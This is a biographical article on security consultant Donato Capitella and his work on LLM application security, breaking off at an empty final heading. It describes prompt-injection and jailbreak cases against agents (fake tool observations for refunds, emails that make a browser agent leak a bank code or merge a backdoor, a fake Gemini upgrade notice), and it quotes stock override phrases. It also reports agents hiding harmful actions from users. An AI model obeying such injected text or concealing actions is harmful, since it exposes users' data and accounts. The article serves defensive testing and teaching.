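# Donato Capitella: security consultant and teacher of LLM application security

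## From penetration testing to LLM security

Donato Capitella is a software engineer and penetration tester who specialises in products that contain large language models. Capitella is a principal security consultant at Reversec, a cybersecurity consultancy that was the consulting unit of the Finnish company WithSecure until 2025. Clients hire Capitella to attack their software before real attackers do. Capitella also publishes research on such attacks, leads the development of Spikee, an open-source testing tool, and runs a technical YouTube channel. Most public information about Capitella's career comes from conference speaker notes and interviews, so it is largely Capitella's own account.

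### One hostile email

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on text, that continues whatever text it receives. To offer email summaries, a company can write a short instruction ("summarise this email"), add the message, send both to an LLM and show the user the output. The product built around the model, including the instruction, the mailbox access and the user interface, is an LLM application. Capitella used email summarisation as a worked example in *Threat modeling LLM apps*, a 2024 interview on the Practical AI podcast. The example is simple and can illustrate most of the field's terms.

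Suppose a stranger sends the user an ordinary-looking invoice. The last line is an instruction to the LLM to end its summary with a link and a warning that the mailbox is about to expire. The LLM receives the company's instruction and the stranger's line in one run of text, and nothing reliably marks which is a command and which is only material to summarize. If the model follows the stranger's line, the user sees a phishing link in a product they trust. This is prompt injection, in which text makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. This example is indirect, because the text came inside something the LLM was reading for the user. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the application. The crude version is "ignore all previous instructions", but Capitella points out that an attacker can also leave the original task alone and add one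 small thing at the end, as the invoice does.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. One of Capitella's favourites tells the model that it is a "do-anything-now agent". Jailbreaking and prompt injection use overlapping techniques, and Capitella sometimes uses the terms interchangeably in conversation, but the invoice example shows why they need separate names. A model would not ordinarily refuse to write a polite sentence about an expiring mailbox. Alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers and users intend, may therefore do much to stop a model giving out bomb recipes without preventing the invoice trick.

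The company might respond with a guardrail, a filter around the LLM that tries to detect unwanted inputs or outputs. One filter could scan incoming mail for injected instructions, and another could look for links in the summary. A second LLM used as the judge can be manipulated by the same instructions, because it has to read them too. Capitella's advice for this case includes checking the domain that the email came from, which mail systems have long done and which doesn't require an LLM.

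An attack can do more harm if the company also lets the summariser send and delete mail. The summariser is then an agent, an LLM application in which the model can call tools. The model writes a request, such as "forward this message to that address", and the application carries it out. The stranger can use the last line to ask the model for the user's ten most recent messages, without having to fool a human reader.

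Before testing any of this, a consultant needs a threat model, which is an account of who might attack the system, what they control, what they want and who would be harmed. Capitella recommends building one informally by asking what data the application feeds to the LLM, which input an attacker can control, and who the victim is. The first answer shows what is worth protecting, because an attacker can extract only the data the LLM receives. For the summariser, the data is the mailbox, the attacker is anyone who knows the address, the input they control is the body of a message, and the victim is the mailbox's owner. A chatbot that sees only public brochures and can only answer questions would pose much less risk, even with the same LLM. For that reason, Capitella finds the question "which is the most secure LLM?" close to meaningless, and compares it to asking whether a knife is secure.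 A knife that cuts well can also hurt someone, so it is more useful to ask whether the person holding it has a safe way to do the job.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a client's system, made to find weaknesses before others do. For the summariser, the tester would send hostile emails to a test mailbox and record which ones worked. This is ordinary consulting, but LLM applications are harder to fix than older software. In an SQL injection, a classic attack on websites, someone types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a prepared statement, which sets the command first and then adds the user's text purely as data. Capitella told Practical AI that this solves the problem for SQL, but that nobody knows the fix for prompt injection. A tester who gets the invoice past the summariser therefore has no single patch to recommend.

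### Before LLMs

Capitella took an MSc in Computer Security at the University of Birmingham in 2010, according to their speaker profile for 44CON, a London security conference. They then worked briefly as a software developer before joining MWR InfoSecurity as a security consultant. The profile lists a workshop at the 2013 conference, so they had probably joined MWR by then.

In the 2024 interview, Capitella recalled taking a machine-learning course at university and finding it boring. They placed it 12 or 13 years earlier, in 2011 or 2012, but this is probably a rough figure, since the Birmingham degree dates from slightly before then. Capitella also recalled developing software for a call centre, where the staff who answered the phones followed a decision tree. For each thing a caller might say, the program offered a fixed set of next steps, and the operator could do and say only those.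 This may well be the brief developer job that 44CON mentions, though Capitella said only that it was a long time ago and before the present job. Capitella used the call centre as an example, arguing that an LLM that takes over such calls should have to follow the same tree that the humans did.

The 2013 workshop was about buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess spills into adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can get the computer to run it as code. At the time, 44CON described Capitella's research as exploit development and mitigation techniques that disrupt common exploitation patterns. Prompt injection, which Capitella worked on a decade later, also turns data into instructions, but its mechanism has little in common with that of a buffer overflow.

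By April 2024 Capitella was a principal security consultant at WithSecure with "over a decade" in cybersecurity, according to *Building Secure LLM Apps into Your Business* (2024), WithSecure's announcement of an event for clients. The speaker notes do not give a date for Capitella's move from MWR to WithSecure. Capitella cannot have worked under the WithSecure name before 2022, because the name dates from that year, when the Finnish security company F-Secure planned to split in two. *F-Secure proposed separation of F-Secure's Consumer Security business through a partial demerger*, from Castrén & Snellman, the law firm that advised on the split, describes the plan. The consumer business was to take the F-Secure name into a new company, while the corporate business stayed in the existing one and became WithSecure. The speaker notes name only MWR, WithSecure and Reversec as Capitella's employers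 in security, so they do not establish whether Capitella ever worked for F-Secure.

WithSecure credits Capitella with leading penetration tests of web applications and networks, along with adversary simulations and purple team exercises. In an adversary simulation, consultants imitate a real attacker with a specific goal, and they may use any route into the organisation that the client has agreed to, including its staff. In a purple team exercise, attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together to check whether the defenders' monitoring detects each attack. Capitella also developed and taught training courses. DeepSec's *Should You Let ChatGPT Control Your Browser?* (2024), an interview ahead of a conference talk in Vienna, names one of them, WithSecure's Secure Software Engineering.

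### ChatGPT and the first client tests

The host of Practical AI suggested that Capitella had "stumbled" into generative AI and its security, and Capitella agreed that this was more or less how it happened. The interest started with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Capitella wanted to know how the material in that dull university course had led to something that could do what ChatGPT did. They studied deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, built neural networks of their own, and started the YouTube channel while still learning how an LLM works, none of which had to do with security.

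WithSecure's clients had begun to ask about generative AI, and Capitella was the person at the firm who had taken an interest in it, so the firm looked at what the clients were building. Capitella said in 2024 that the firm had started testing the security of LLM applications the previous year. The early work covered client systems and some open-source projects, and was meant to show what an attacker could do with prompt injection and jailbreaks in a real product, and where these attacks did not matter.

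Capitella gave DeepSec the same order of events: amazement at ChatGPT, then study, then the applications that clients had started to build. Both accounts come from Capitella, so they are not independent evidence, but the dates fit WithSecure's advertising. For an event on 11 April 2024, WithSecure advertised a demonstration of prompt injection against agents, with Capitella as the specialist, and named the security of autonomous agents as their current research interest. Whatever the exact month of the first test, the hobby had become a public specialism within about a year and a half of ChatGPT's release.

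Capitella remained enthusiastic about LLMs as an engineer after starting to test them. They told Practical AI that, as an engineer, what they most want from LLMs is autonomous agents that actually work. As an attacker, they also want to see agents in everything, so that they can break every one. In Capitella's view, most ethical hackers do the job out of curiosity and because it is fun, and society benefits as a by-product, although security firms like to tell customers that protecting society is the motive. This generalisation about the profession rests only on experience, but it matches how Capitella describes coming to LLMs.

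### From WithSecure to Reversec

Capitella's employer changed soon afterwards. On 23 January 2025 WithSecure (2025) announced an agreement to sell its cybersecurity consulting business to Neqst, a Swedish firm that invests only in technology companies. WithSecure had been moving away from consulting since a change of strategy in October 2023, and wanted to concentrate on Elements, its line of security products. The two sides valued the business at EUR 22.5 million before any adjustment for cash and debt. Neqst was to pay 60% of this on completion. The other 40% depended on how the business performed in 2025 and 2026, with instalments due early in 2026 and 2027. WithSecure expected about 250 employees in Finland, the UK, Sweden, Denmark, Singapore, Italy and the US to transfer with the business.

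Reversec (2025) announced its launch under its new name on 28 April, describing itself as a consultancy for offensive security, which means finding weaknesses by attacking. It claimed a lineage from five companies, MWR InfoSecurity, F-Secure, WithSecure, nSense and Inverse Path. Two days later, *Reversec launches with offensive approach to cybersecurity* (Salmon, 2025) in the trade press called it independent, although WithSecure still owned the business for another month. WithSecure (2025) reported the completion of the sale on 31 May. The fixed part of the price was EUR 13.5 million, subject to an adjustment for net assets, and about 230 employees transferred, some 20 fewer than the January estimate.

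For Capitella the change seems to have been mostly one of name. They have said that the people stayed the same. In October 2025 they claimed that the generative AI pipeline had tripled. A consultancy's pipeline usually includes work that clients are still discussing, so the claim is better evidence of demand than of the number of tests completed, and it comes from someone whose firm sells those tests. That month Capitella returned to the Practical AI podcast for *Dealing with increasingly complicated agents* (2025) and told stories from penetration tests of agents. In March 2026 Reversec appointed Åse Holmberg Zetterlund, previously a managing director at Accenture, as its new chief executive. *Reversec names Åse Holmberg Zetterlund as Chief Executive* (Salivio, 2026) describes the brief as international expansion.

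Speaker notes from 2026 describe Capitella as a software engineer and principal security consultant at Reversec. The same text appears in BSidesLuxembourg's *Donato Capitella* (2026), for a talk on 8 May, and in the notes for the European conference in Vienna run by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. It gives Capitella's experience as "over 15 years". In February 2025, the SecTools Podcast (2025) put it at "over 12" in its description of an interview. The figures differ by three years, although the notes were written only about fifteen months apart. Both figures are minimums, consistent with a career that began soon after a degree in 2010, and the older one may have been out of date.

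The 2026 notes also say that Capitella has spent the past three years researching and assessing generative AI applications, which again points to a start in 2023. They list three subjects from that period: multi-chain prompt injection, in which hostile text passes through several LLM calls in a row; the security of ReAct agents, which alternate between written reasoning and tool use; and the testing of guardrails.

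## Attacks on LLM agents and the controls drawn from them

In Capitella's first published attack on an agent, the 2023 study *Synthetic Recollections*, they built a customer-service chatbot for a fictional bookseller and tricked it into paying refunds that the shop did not owe. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could look up a customer's orders and decide whether they qualified for a refund. The shop allowed refunds only when a book had not arrived within two weeks. WithSecure's Adam Pilkey summarised the work in *Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents* (2023).

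### False memories in a bookshop

The chatbot was a ReAct agent, short for "reasoning plus action". It consisted of an LLM, some tools and an ordinary program that connected them. In a ReAct agent, the program sends the LLM the customer's request and a description of the tools. The LLM writes a "thought", for example that it needs the order date, and then an action, such as a query to the order database. The program finds the action in the text, runs the tool and adds the result as an "observation". It then sends the whole text back to the LLM, and the loop repeats until the LLM produces an answer for the customer.

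This growing text is the LLM's only memory between steps, so the LLM has no other record against which to check something that looks like an observation. Capitella, playing the customer, supplied text containing false order dates, which the agent took for the result of a database lookup it had already made. The agent then applied the two-week rule to those dates and processed the refund. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them.

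The attacker was the customer, who controlled only what they typed, and the shop lost the money. Repeating the refund policy more firmly in the LLM's instructions would not have helped much, because the agent was already following the policy. A better control is for the refund function to look up the delivery date itself and reject the refund if the order doesn't qualify. More generally, Pilkey recommends treating the LLM as untrusted and keeping control of decisions outside it. Pilkey also recommends minimal privileges, human oversight of critical operations, and message formats that separate the user's words from other content, but notes that these formats are imperfect.

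### The logged-in browser

Anyone whose text a browser agent might read can attack it, whereas the bookshop attacker had to be the person using the chatbot. In 2024 WithSecure published a study of Taxy AI, an open-source browser extension released as a research preview. WithSecure chose a preview to avoid singling out a commercial product. Capitella gave a talk under the study's title at DeepSec that November and had already described the work to Practical AI as something "we" did, so the study was at least partly Capitella's work.

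Taxy AI runs the ReAct loop on web pages. At each step it reduces the current page to the parts that matter for interaction, such as buttons and text fields, numbers them, and sends them to the LLM with the user's task and a record of earlier thoughts and actions. The LLM can only click on page elements or type into them, but the user's browser is already logged in to their mail, their code and perhaps their bank, where most of what people do is clicking and typing. A hostile page therefore only has to get its text into the prompt, and the agent puts it there as a normal part of reading the page.

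In the first demonstration, the user asked the agent to go through their unread email. One message came from an attacker, who controlled only its contents. After reading it, the agent searched the mailbox for a confidential bank code and emailed the code to the attacker. In the second, the user managed a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and asked the agent to review the open issues (reports of bugs and requests). The attacker had filed one of these issues and proposed a code change containing a backdoor, a hidden way in. The agent followed the issue to the proposed change and merged it into the project. This could have harmed everyone who later ran the software, as well as the user.

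Both attacks were visible to anyone watching the screen. The researchers also tried to make the agent write uninformative thoughts, so that its log would reveal less. This tended to backfire in longer attacks, because those thoughts were Taxy AI's only memory and it could lose track of what it had done. WithSecure expected concealment to be much easier in agents with a second memory that the user never sees.

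WithSecure called human approval of every action the "gold standard" of defence. Taxy AI had no such feature, although some newer agents offered a step-by-step mode. A user could have stopped either attack by refusing to approve the "send" or "merge" step. However, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in 2026 that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour. Asking only about sensitive actions would be less tiring, but Taxy AI's design makes that awkward. An application with a separate "send email" tool can ask for approval before using it. If the only tool is "click", the program must first work out which clicks send something.

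Commercial browser agents raised the same worry. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, one expert told Fortune (2025) that the main risk was that it "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". OpenAI's chief information security officer said the company was researching and mitigating prompt injection.

### Gemini and the activation code

In *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* (2024), Capitella also showed how a hostile email could make Google's Gemini Advanced try to trick a user who had asked it to summarise their recent messages. After the summary, Gemini displayed what looked like its own notice, offering an upgrade and asking the user to submit an activation code. The code was a secret from another email, disguised by encoding. The attacker controlled one message, and nothing leaked unless the user fell for the notice.

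The attack needed a gullible user because Google had blocked the easier routes. A browser fetches images automatically, so if an attacker can get an assistant to display an image whose web address contains private data, the data leaves without a click. Gemini ended the chat with an error whenever Capitella tried this. Links with private data in their addresses failed too. (On Practical AI, Capitella described the victim as disclosing the information by going to a link. The written study is more precise, and there the victim has to submit the code.)

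Capitella reported the weakness on 19 May 2024. Google classed it as an abuse risk on 30 May and said the next day that it would not fix it for the time being. The filters had dealt with images and links, which a program can recognise, but a false statement in ordinary English still got through. In April 2026, Adam Gavish wrote on behalf of Google's generative AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is not a problem to solve once and move on from.

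Capitella's *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks* then showed that hostile text can pass through the earlier LLM calls in a chain and take over the final answer.

### One customer's text, another customer's account

WithSecure's *Generative AI Security* describes a start-up that was building a support agent with access to customer accounts and the ability to change details such as addresses. The consultants, whom the case study does not name, found that the agent's account tool let the LLM choose which user ID to act on. A customer who injected instructions could have had the agent open or alter someone else's account. The consultants advised the start-up to take the user ID from the login session instead of the LLM. After that change, the LLM could not reach another customer's account, whatever ID it produced. The start-up also added guardrails, but the session change is the stronger protection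 because it doesn't depend on detecting the attack.

In 2025 Capitella's colleague William Taylor tested a system for handling support email, in which one customer's email could shape the company's reply to another. The attacker only needed to be able to email the company, as any customer can. The other customer had good reason to trust a reply from the company's own address. Session checks like those that fixed the start-up's agent would not be enough here, because the harm is in the wording of a reply the company means to send. The most direct control is to keep one customer's messages out of the prompt that answers another. If the product depends on learning from earlier correspondence, that may be impractical, and the company would instead have to check replies for unexpected links or requests and have staff approve them.

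### The LLM Application Security Canvas

Capitella and colleagues turned what they learned from such tests into a one-page diagram, the LLM Application Security Canvas. It shows an application as a pipeline from untrusted input through the prompt and the LLM to the output and any tool calls, and lists controls for each point. WithSecure offered it for download with Capitella's April 2024 webinar.

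The better-known reference is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, a ranked list of risks with prompt injection first. Capitella told Practical AI that clients who had to deploy a product needed something else, because some of the risks have fixes while others, including prompt injection, are unsolved. Developers can use the Top 10 to identify risks and the Canvas to decide which controls to use and where.

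The diagram's first rule is to treat every LLM as untrusted. An early version, WithSecure's 2.0, contained only this rule. Version 2.3 added three more: validate outputs, validate inputs, and moderate content adaptively, which includes suspending users who repeatedly set off alerts.

Capitella starts with the output, although it comes late in the pipeline, because the application shows it to a user or acts on it. The application should block links, images and code such as JavaScript unless they are on a list of permitted items. If the LLM should return structured data, the application should accept only the expected fields and values. Capitella admits that outputs are also the hardest part. A short message in brackets telling the user to send money contains no link or code, so it can pass all these checks, much as the false upgrade notice got past Google's.

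Next come the inputs, where many of the checks don't need an LLM:

- **Topic.** A financial assistant has no reason to answer questions about politics.
- **Length.** Few applications need to accept 40,000 or 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), and inputs of that size are expensive even when nobody is attacking.
- **Language.** An application that expects English should check that it is getting English, since many jailbreaks use languages that the model's developers did not cover in fine-tuning.
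- **Origin.** The application can check the reputation of a web page's domain.

Specialised classifiers can look for known injection patterns. Capitella calls these detectors probabilistic and says a determined attacker can get past them. The WithSecure diagram also suggests ways to help the LLM distinguish instructions from data, such as putting marker strings around untrusted text.

For tool calls, the Canvas recommends the fewest possible privileges, checks in the systems that receive the calls, and human approval of all sensitive actions. Capitella's reason is that developers should never rely on the prompt to stop an LLM from doing something. These controls would have made the most difference to the bookshop and the start-up. The Canvas gives no figures for how much protection each control adds, but access checks seem stronger than filters because they still work after the LLM has followed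 the attacker's instructions. They can't stop a misleading reply, though, and they depend on the developer knowing who should be allowed to do what. Capitella later took up design patterns that restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text.

### How often the attacks succeed

One successful attack shows that a design is exploitable. A refund tool that accepts a delivery date from the LLM without checking it is badly designed even if nine attacks out of ten fail. But a demonstration is poor evidence of how often attacks succeed, because the person running it can keep adjusting the hostile text until it works. Neither the browser study nor the Gemini study reports an attack success rate. The early demonstrations also used models that are now years out of date.

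In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (May 2026), Mohammadreza Rashidi measured how often attacks succeeded. Rashidi wrote 20 office tasks involving calendars, email, files, access permissions and deletions, each with a planned sequence of three tool calls. In each attack run, the test program added a hostile instruction to the result of one tool, and Rashidi varied which one. The rest of the result was genuine, whereas the customer in the bookshop attack invented a tool result. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made a tool call containing the attacker's target, such as an email address, and not if it just mentioned the target in an answer. The study took 460 runs and cost 36 cents.

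OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave these results, with 20 runs for each position:

| Tool result with the hostile text | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate is the chance that the agent reaches the text multiplied by the chance that it then follows it. For the first position this is 18/20 × 12/18, or 60%. The rate falls at the second position mostly because the agent often finished its task before calling the second tool, so it never reached the text there. Rashidi suggests that agents also become harder to divert after receiving some harmless results, but seven runs per position are too few to establish that. No task needed a fourth or fifth tool, so the zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence about longer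 jobs.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the injected instructions at any position. When the first tool result was hostile, Haiku called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs and so never saw the text. In the other 11, it used at least one tool and resisted the attack. Rashidi warns that Haiku's rate would "collapse toward" GPT-4o-mini's 60% in a product that forced it to use its tools. The data don't support so strong a prediction, since Haiku resisted in all 11 runs where it used them. The more modest warning that a model can look secure partly because it does less of the work is sound. Even if all 20 runs are counted, zero successful attacks is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

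The wording of the hostile text may also matter. When the text was in the first tool result, GPT-4o-mini followed a plain request in 25% of runs and a request that assigned it a new role in 75%, but with 20 runs for each wording, Rashidi could not rule out chance. Limiting the agent to three, five or seven turns made almost no difference. Rashidi recommends cleaning at least the first tool result, where 12 of the 18 successes occurred, and also the second for tasks that involve files. Hostile text in the second result succeeded in three of the four file tasks, and an attacker who knew that a product cleaned only the first result would target the second.

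All the tool results were simulated, and neither model is among the strongest now in use, so the 60% is not an estimate for a current product. The gap between the two models is more informative because it shows that the same application can be easy or hard to hijack depending on its model, which no single demonstration can reveal. Developers have begun to pay for tests on current products. According to Willison, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect prompt injections on two coding agents, its own Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using the versions that were public on 17 July 2026.

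Tests like these don't show how often anyone attacks a real product. The software vendor Robylon reports that OWASP's 2026 list, published in August, again ranks prompt injection first, with practitioners' votes given three times the weight of documented incidents. Prompt injection accounts for very few of those incidents. OWASP attributes this to the effort experienced teams put into defence, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, or if victims had not noticed.

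## Spikee, a tool for testing LLM applications

Spikee is an open-source program that sends a batch of hostile inputs to an LLM application and counts how many work. The name, pronounced "spiky", is short for "Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation". Capitella is its lead developer, according to speaker notes from OWASP. WithSecure released Spikee in January 2025, and Reversec has developed it since the consultancy changed its name. Spikee gives testers an attack success rate, which the browser and Gemini demonstrations lacked, though the number is easy to misread.

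### Fitting a test into a week

A consultant testing an LLM application may have only five or six days. The client may limit requests, since each one costs money and heavy traffic can slow the product. Some clients don't let the test machine reach outside networks. The product may not have a chat window, because the LLM summarises documents or tags records inside a larger system. 44CON's *Another Prompt Bites the Dust* (2025), the abstract of a talk about Spikee, says the method came out of two years of such "time-constrained assessments".

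Reversec's *Spikee* (2025) describes two existing tools for testing bare models, garak and Giskard, as aimed at generic jailbreaks, such as requests for bomb recipes. A company that has added an LLM to its webmail is more likely to ask whether a stranger could use an email to steal information from a customer's mailbox. Spikee's standard tests cover such harms, including data theft, hostile scripts that run in the user's browser, and answers long enough to waste computing time. This contrast is Reversec's, and the developers of the other tools might draw it less sharply.

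According to Reversec's *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation*, the tester usually starts by writing an adapter, a short program that passes a test input to the client's application and returns the answer. The adapter handles whatever is specific to that client, such as the login or the message format, so the rest of Spikee works the same way for a chatbot as for an email summariser. Testers can also export the inputs to Burp Suite, a program they already use to alter and resend web requests.

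Most Spikee tests combine an ordinary document, an instruction to do the harm the attacker wants, and text meant to make the model obey that instruction. The number of combinations grows quickly, and Spikee's general test set from December 2024 had 1,912 entries. In the January 2025 launch article, *Spikee*, Capitella recommended a small set built around the client's product, because thousands of generic attacks would be "costly, slow, and inefficient". If the set is still too big, Spikee can draw a random sample, and draw the same one again when the client wants a retest.

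Spikee then checks which attacks worked. A simple method is to apply a fixed rule, such as searching each answer for a string that should appear only if the attack succeeded. Fixed rules can detect many of the conventional security harms that Spikee focuses on. Other harms, such as giving personal investment advice, leave no such string, so the tester can have a second LLM compare the answer with a written description of what counts. This judge can be wrong. It also normally needs a network connection, so for restricted environments Reversec provides a placeholder judge that lets the tester save the answers and judge them later.

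Testers can also run Spikee on a guardrail alone. Reversec's *Spikee* guide of December 2025 points out that text might get past the guardrail but still fail against the model behind it.

### Nineteen successes out of sixty

Capitella illustrated the process with LLM WebMail, a demonstration application with a button that summarised the user's inbox. The application joined the emails into one block of text and asked an LLM for the essentials. One email contained a password reset link with a secret token. An attacker wanted this token and could send the user an email.

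The attack used the image trick that Google had blocked in Gemini, this time with the token in the image's web address. Capitella wrote one instruction for this attack and added it to a dull email about a colleague's holiday. Combining these with 15 styles of persuasion, some in several wordings, and two ways of setting the hostile text apart from the rest of the message produced 60 entries. For each entry, the adapter sent the application the hostile email and two genuine ones, including the password reset.

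Of the 60 attacks, 19 succeeded, an attack success rate of 31.67%. Eight of the styles worked at least once and seven never did, including the "do-anything-now" persona, which failed all six times. Without those seven styles, the rate would have been 19 out of 36, or 53%, for the same application. Attacks succeeded 12 times out of 30 with one way of marking off the text and 7 times out of 30 with the other, a gap that chance could explain.

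One successful attack is enough to show the client that a stranger could take over the user's account on another service. If the application refused to display images from unknown addresses, none of the 19 attacks would have delivered the token, whatever the model wrote. The launch article refers readers to the LLM Application Security Canvas for controls like this one.

### Reading the rate

The rate is most useful for comparisons when everything else stays the same. Capitella suggests measuring it before and after a change, such as a new guardrail. A large drop shows that the change works against those attacks. Capitella also warns that a low rate does not show that an application is secure. The first version of Spikee sent only prepared texts. Adaptive attacks, however, use the model's responses to search for a prompt that works, and published ones had reached nearly 100% against leading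 models.

In Reversec's early benchmark of 19 models, the success rate of injections depended heavily on the text around them. With a bare prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 4% of the injections and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B followed 90%. The testers then put marker strings around the untrusted document, as the Canvas recommends. This made 15 of the 19 models slightly or much more vulnerable, and OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 57% to 69%. When the testers also added a system message, which holds an application's standing instructions, GPT-4o fell to 29% and OpenAI's o1-preview to zero, but Llama stayed at 91%. Perhaps markers help only when the model has been told what they mean and follows that instruction. These models are long out of date, so the figures are not useful for choosing one to buy.

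Since version 0.2, Spikee can also retry a failed attack with variations until one works or it reaches a limit. An entry counts as a success if any variation works. A product with a 30% attack success rate after one try per entry is much easier to compromise than one that reaches 30% only after up to 50 tries. Spikee reports the first-try and final rates separately. Reversec's June 2025 *Spikee* guide describes the aim as learning "how easily" an attacker can compromise a system, and whether well-known techniques are enough.

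### Jailbreaks as password guesses

Capitella compares jailbreaking to guessing a password. Somebody with unlimited tries will eventually get in, so security depends on how much effort that takes, and websites limit the tries. The launch article applies the same idea to guardrails, saying that the application should count each user's suspicious attempts and temporarily suspend anyone who makes too many. Even a guardrail that a determined attacker could get past is then useful as an alarm.

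If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 10%, that chance is 27% for three attempts and 99.5% for fifty. When *p* is 1%, it is 3% for three attempts and 39.5% for fifty. In either case, suspending a user after three attempts would greatly reduce the chance of a successful attack, provided that the guardrail detects the attempts.

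Attackers make attempts in bulk when nobody stops them. The AI security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, which was still 8,648 attacks.

Real attempts are not independent, however. An average of 10% could mean that every attack works one time in ten, or that one attack in ten always works and the others never do. Repeating a failed attack makes sense only in the first case. Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. But thousands of similar attempts may add little to the chance of success. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes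 a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from an assistant by emailing it. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and all 6,000 attempts failed. If each attempt had had even an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded.

A suspended attacker can open another account. With three attempts per account, fifty attempts take 17 accounts, which is a nuisance on a free service but a serious obstacle at a bank that checks identity documents. Attackers can also practise elsewhere. Unlike someone guessing a password, an attacker can perfect an injection on their own copy of a product and may then need only one attempt on the victim's. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between agents, depending on the model.

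The analogy is weakest for indirect injection. In the webmail demonstration, the attacker sends the email but the victim asks for the summary, so a counter that tracks users would count the alert against the victim. An attacker could deliberately lock someone out by sending a few emails that any guardrail would recognise. Password lockouts have a similar weakness, since anyone who knows a username can enter wrong passwords for it. Something similar happened in Irarrázaval's challenge, when the flood of incoming mail led to the suspension of a Google account. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) notes that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so a locked-out victim might not know why. Quarantining the message and counting the alert against its sender would be fairer, although new email addresses are even easier to get than new accounts.

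False alarms are also a problem. Reversec's early guardrail benchmark included 30 harmless documents, and each guardrail flagged between one and ten of them. If false alarms were independent and happened at the lowest rate, one in 30, a user who submitted 50 harmless documents would set off three or more alerts about 23% of the time. A fixed limit of three alerts would then suspend many innocent users. Capitella recommends adjustable thresholds and detailed logs, which at least let a company discover this and raise the limit.

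### Releases and contributors

Spikee 0.1.0 is dated 27 January 2025 on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, four days after WithSecure announced the sale of its consulting business. WithSecure's *spikee* guide for that version already covered models, guardrails and whole applications. In it, WithSecure asked outsiders for new attacks, more adapters and an extension for Burp Suite. The next release on PyPI, 0.2.1, came on 6 May under Capitella's new Reversec address, about a week after the firm launched under that name. The 0.2 series added the separate judges and the retries. In June the installation instructions still directed users to WithSecure's code repository.

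Version 0.5.0, released on 16 December 2025, changed how testers plug their own adapters, attacks and judges into Spikee, and three more releases followed within 24 hours. Reversec's *Spikee* guide for version 0.6.0, released on 26 January 2026, introduced attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. These matter for chatbots because a model that refuses a direct request may comply when led to it gradually. Spikee had reached version 0.7.2 by 8 April. A later version, 0.9.4, has a web interface for building tests and exploring results, and needs fewer supporting packages.

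PyPI lists Capitella's address in the author field for all 23 releases from January 2025 to April 2026. That fits the title of lead developer but doesn't show who wrote which part. Capitella wrote "we" in the launch article, and the guides credit first WithSecure Consulting and then Reversec Labs, without naming individual colleagues or outside contributors. Reversec also adapted work from outside the project. One test set draws on about 1,400 jailbreak prompts that TrustAIRLab had collected from sites such as Discord and Reddit, and one of the retry methods comes from a 2024 paper by John Hughes and colleagues.

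Spikee has had some attention from outside Reversec. In Mindstone's *Practical LLM Security*, a presenter explains the tool and calls the firm "awesome", but this is a recommendation, not a test. The published success rates come from Spikee's own developers. A more informative study would compare what two testers found after a week each on the same application, one using Spikee and the other a tool such as garak, but nobody seems to have published one.

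## Teaching and public arguments

Capitella first taught how LLMs work and only later turned to security. Their YouTube channel has a series called LLM Chronicles, and OWASP speaker notes list a blog of the same name. An early episode, *LLM Chronicles #2.1*, introduces neural networks and multi-layer perceptrons. A multi-layer perceptron is a simple neural network whose units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. LLMs also contain such layers, so the episode is useful background for Capitella's later public arguments about how much training can guarantee about a model's behaviour.

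Capitella gave security executives more practical advice at a breakfast briefing at the Goring Hotel in London, according to Teiss' *The Expert View*, an article that WithSecure sponsored. Capitella told the guests not to penetration-test the LLM, since they already knew it had weaknesses, but to test the application they were building around it. Capitella also gave a rough count at the event, which was meant to sell such tests. Capitella said they had tested more than 25 systems built by clients in the previous seven months, and that only 10 were in production because the rest needed changes.

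Capitella's conference talks are for people who build or attack software. Capitella demonstrated the attacks on browser agents at DeepSec in November 2024 and presented Spikee at 44CON in 2025, focusing on how to get past guardrails. A 40-minute talk for BSidesLuxembourg on 8 May 2026 was about how to design them. Capitella argued that applications had grown into long chains of LLM calls and tools, so a filter on one prompt could not protect them. Capitella said developers should instead follow the data through the whole chain, enforce permissions along the way, and have the application respond when it detects an attack.

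### The most secure LLM

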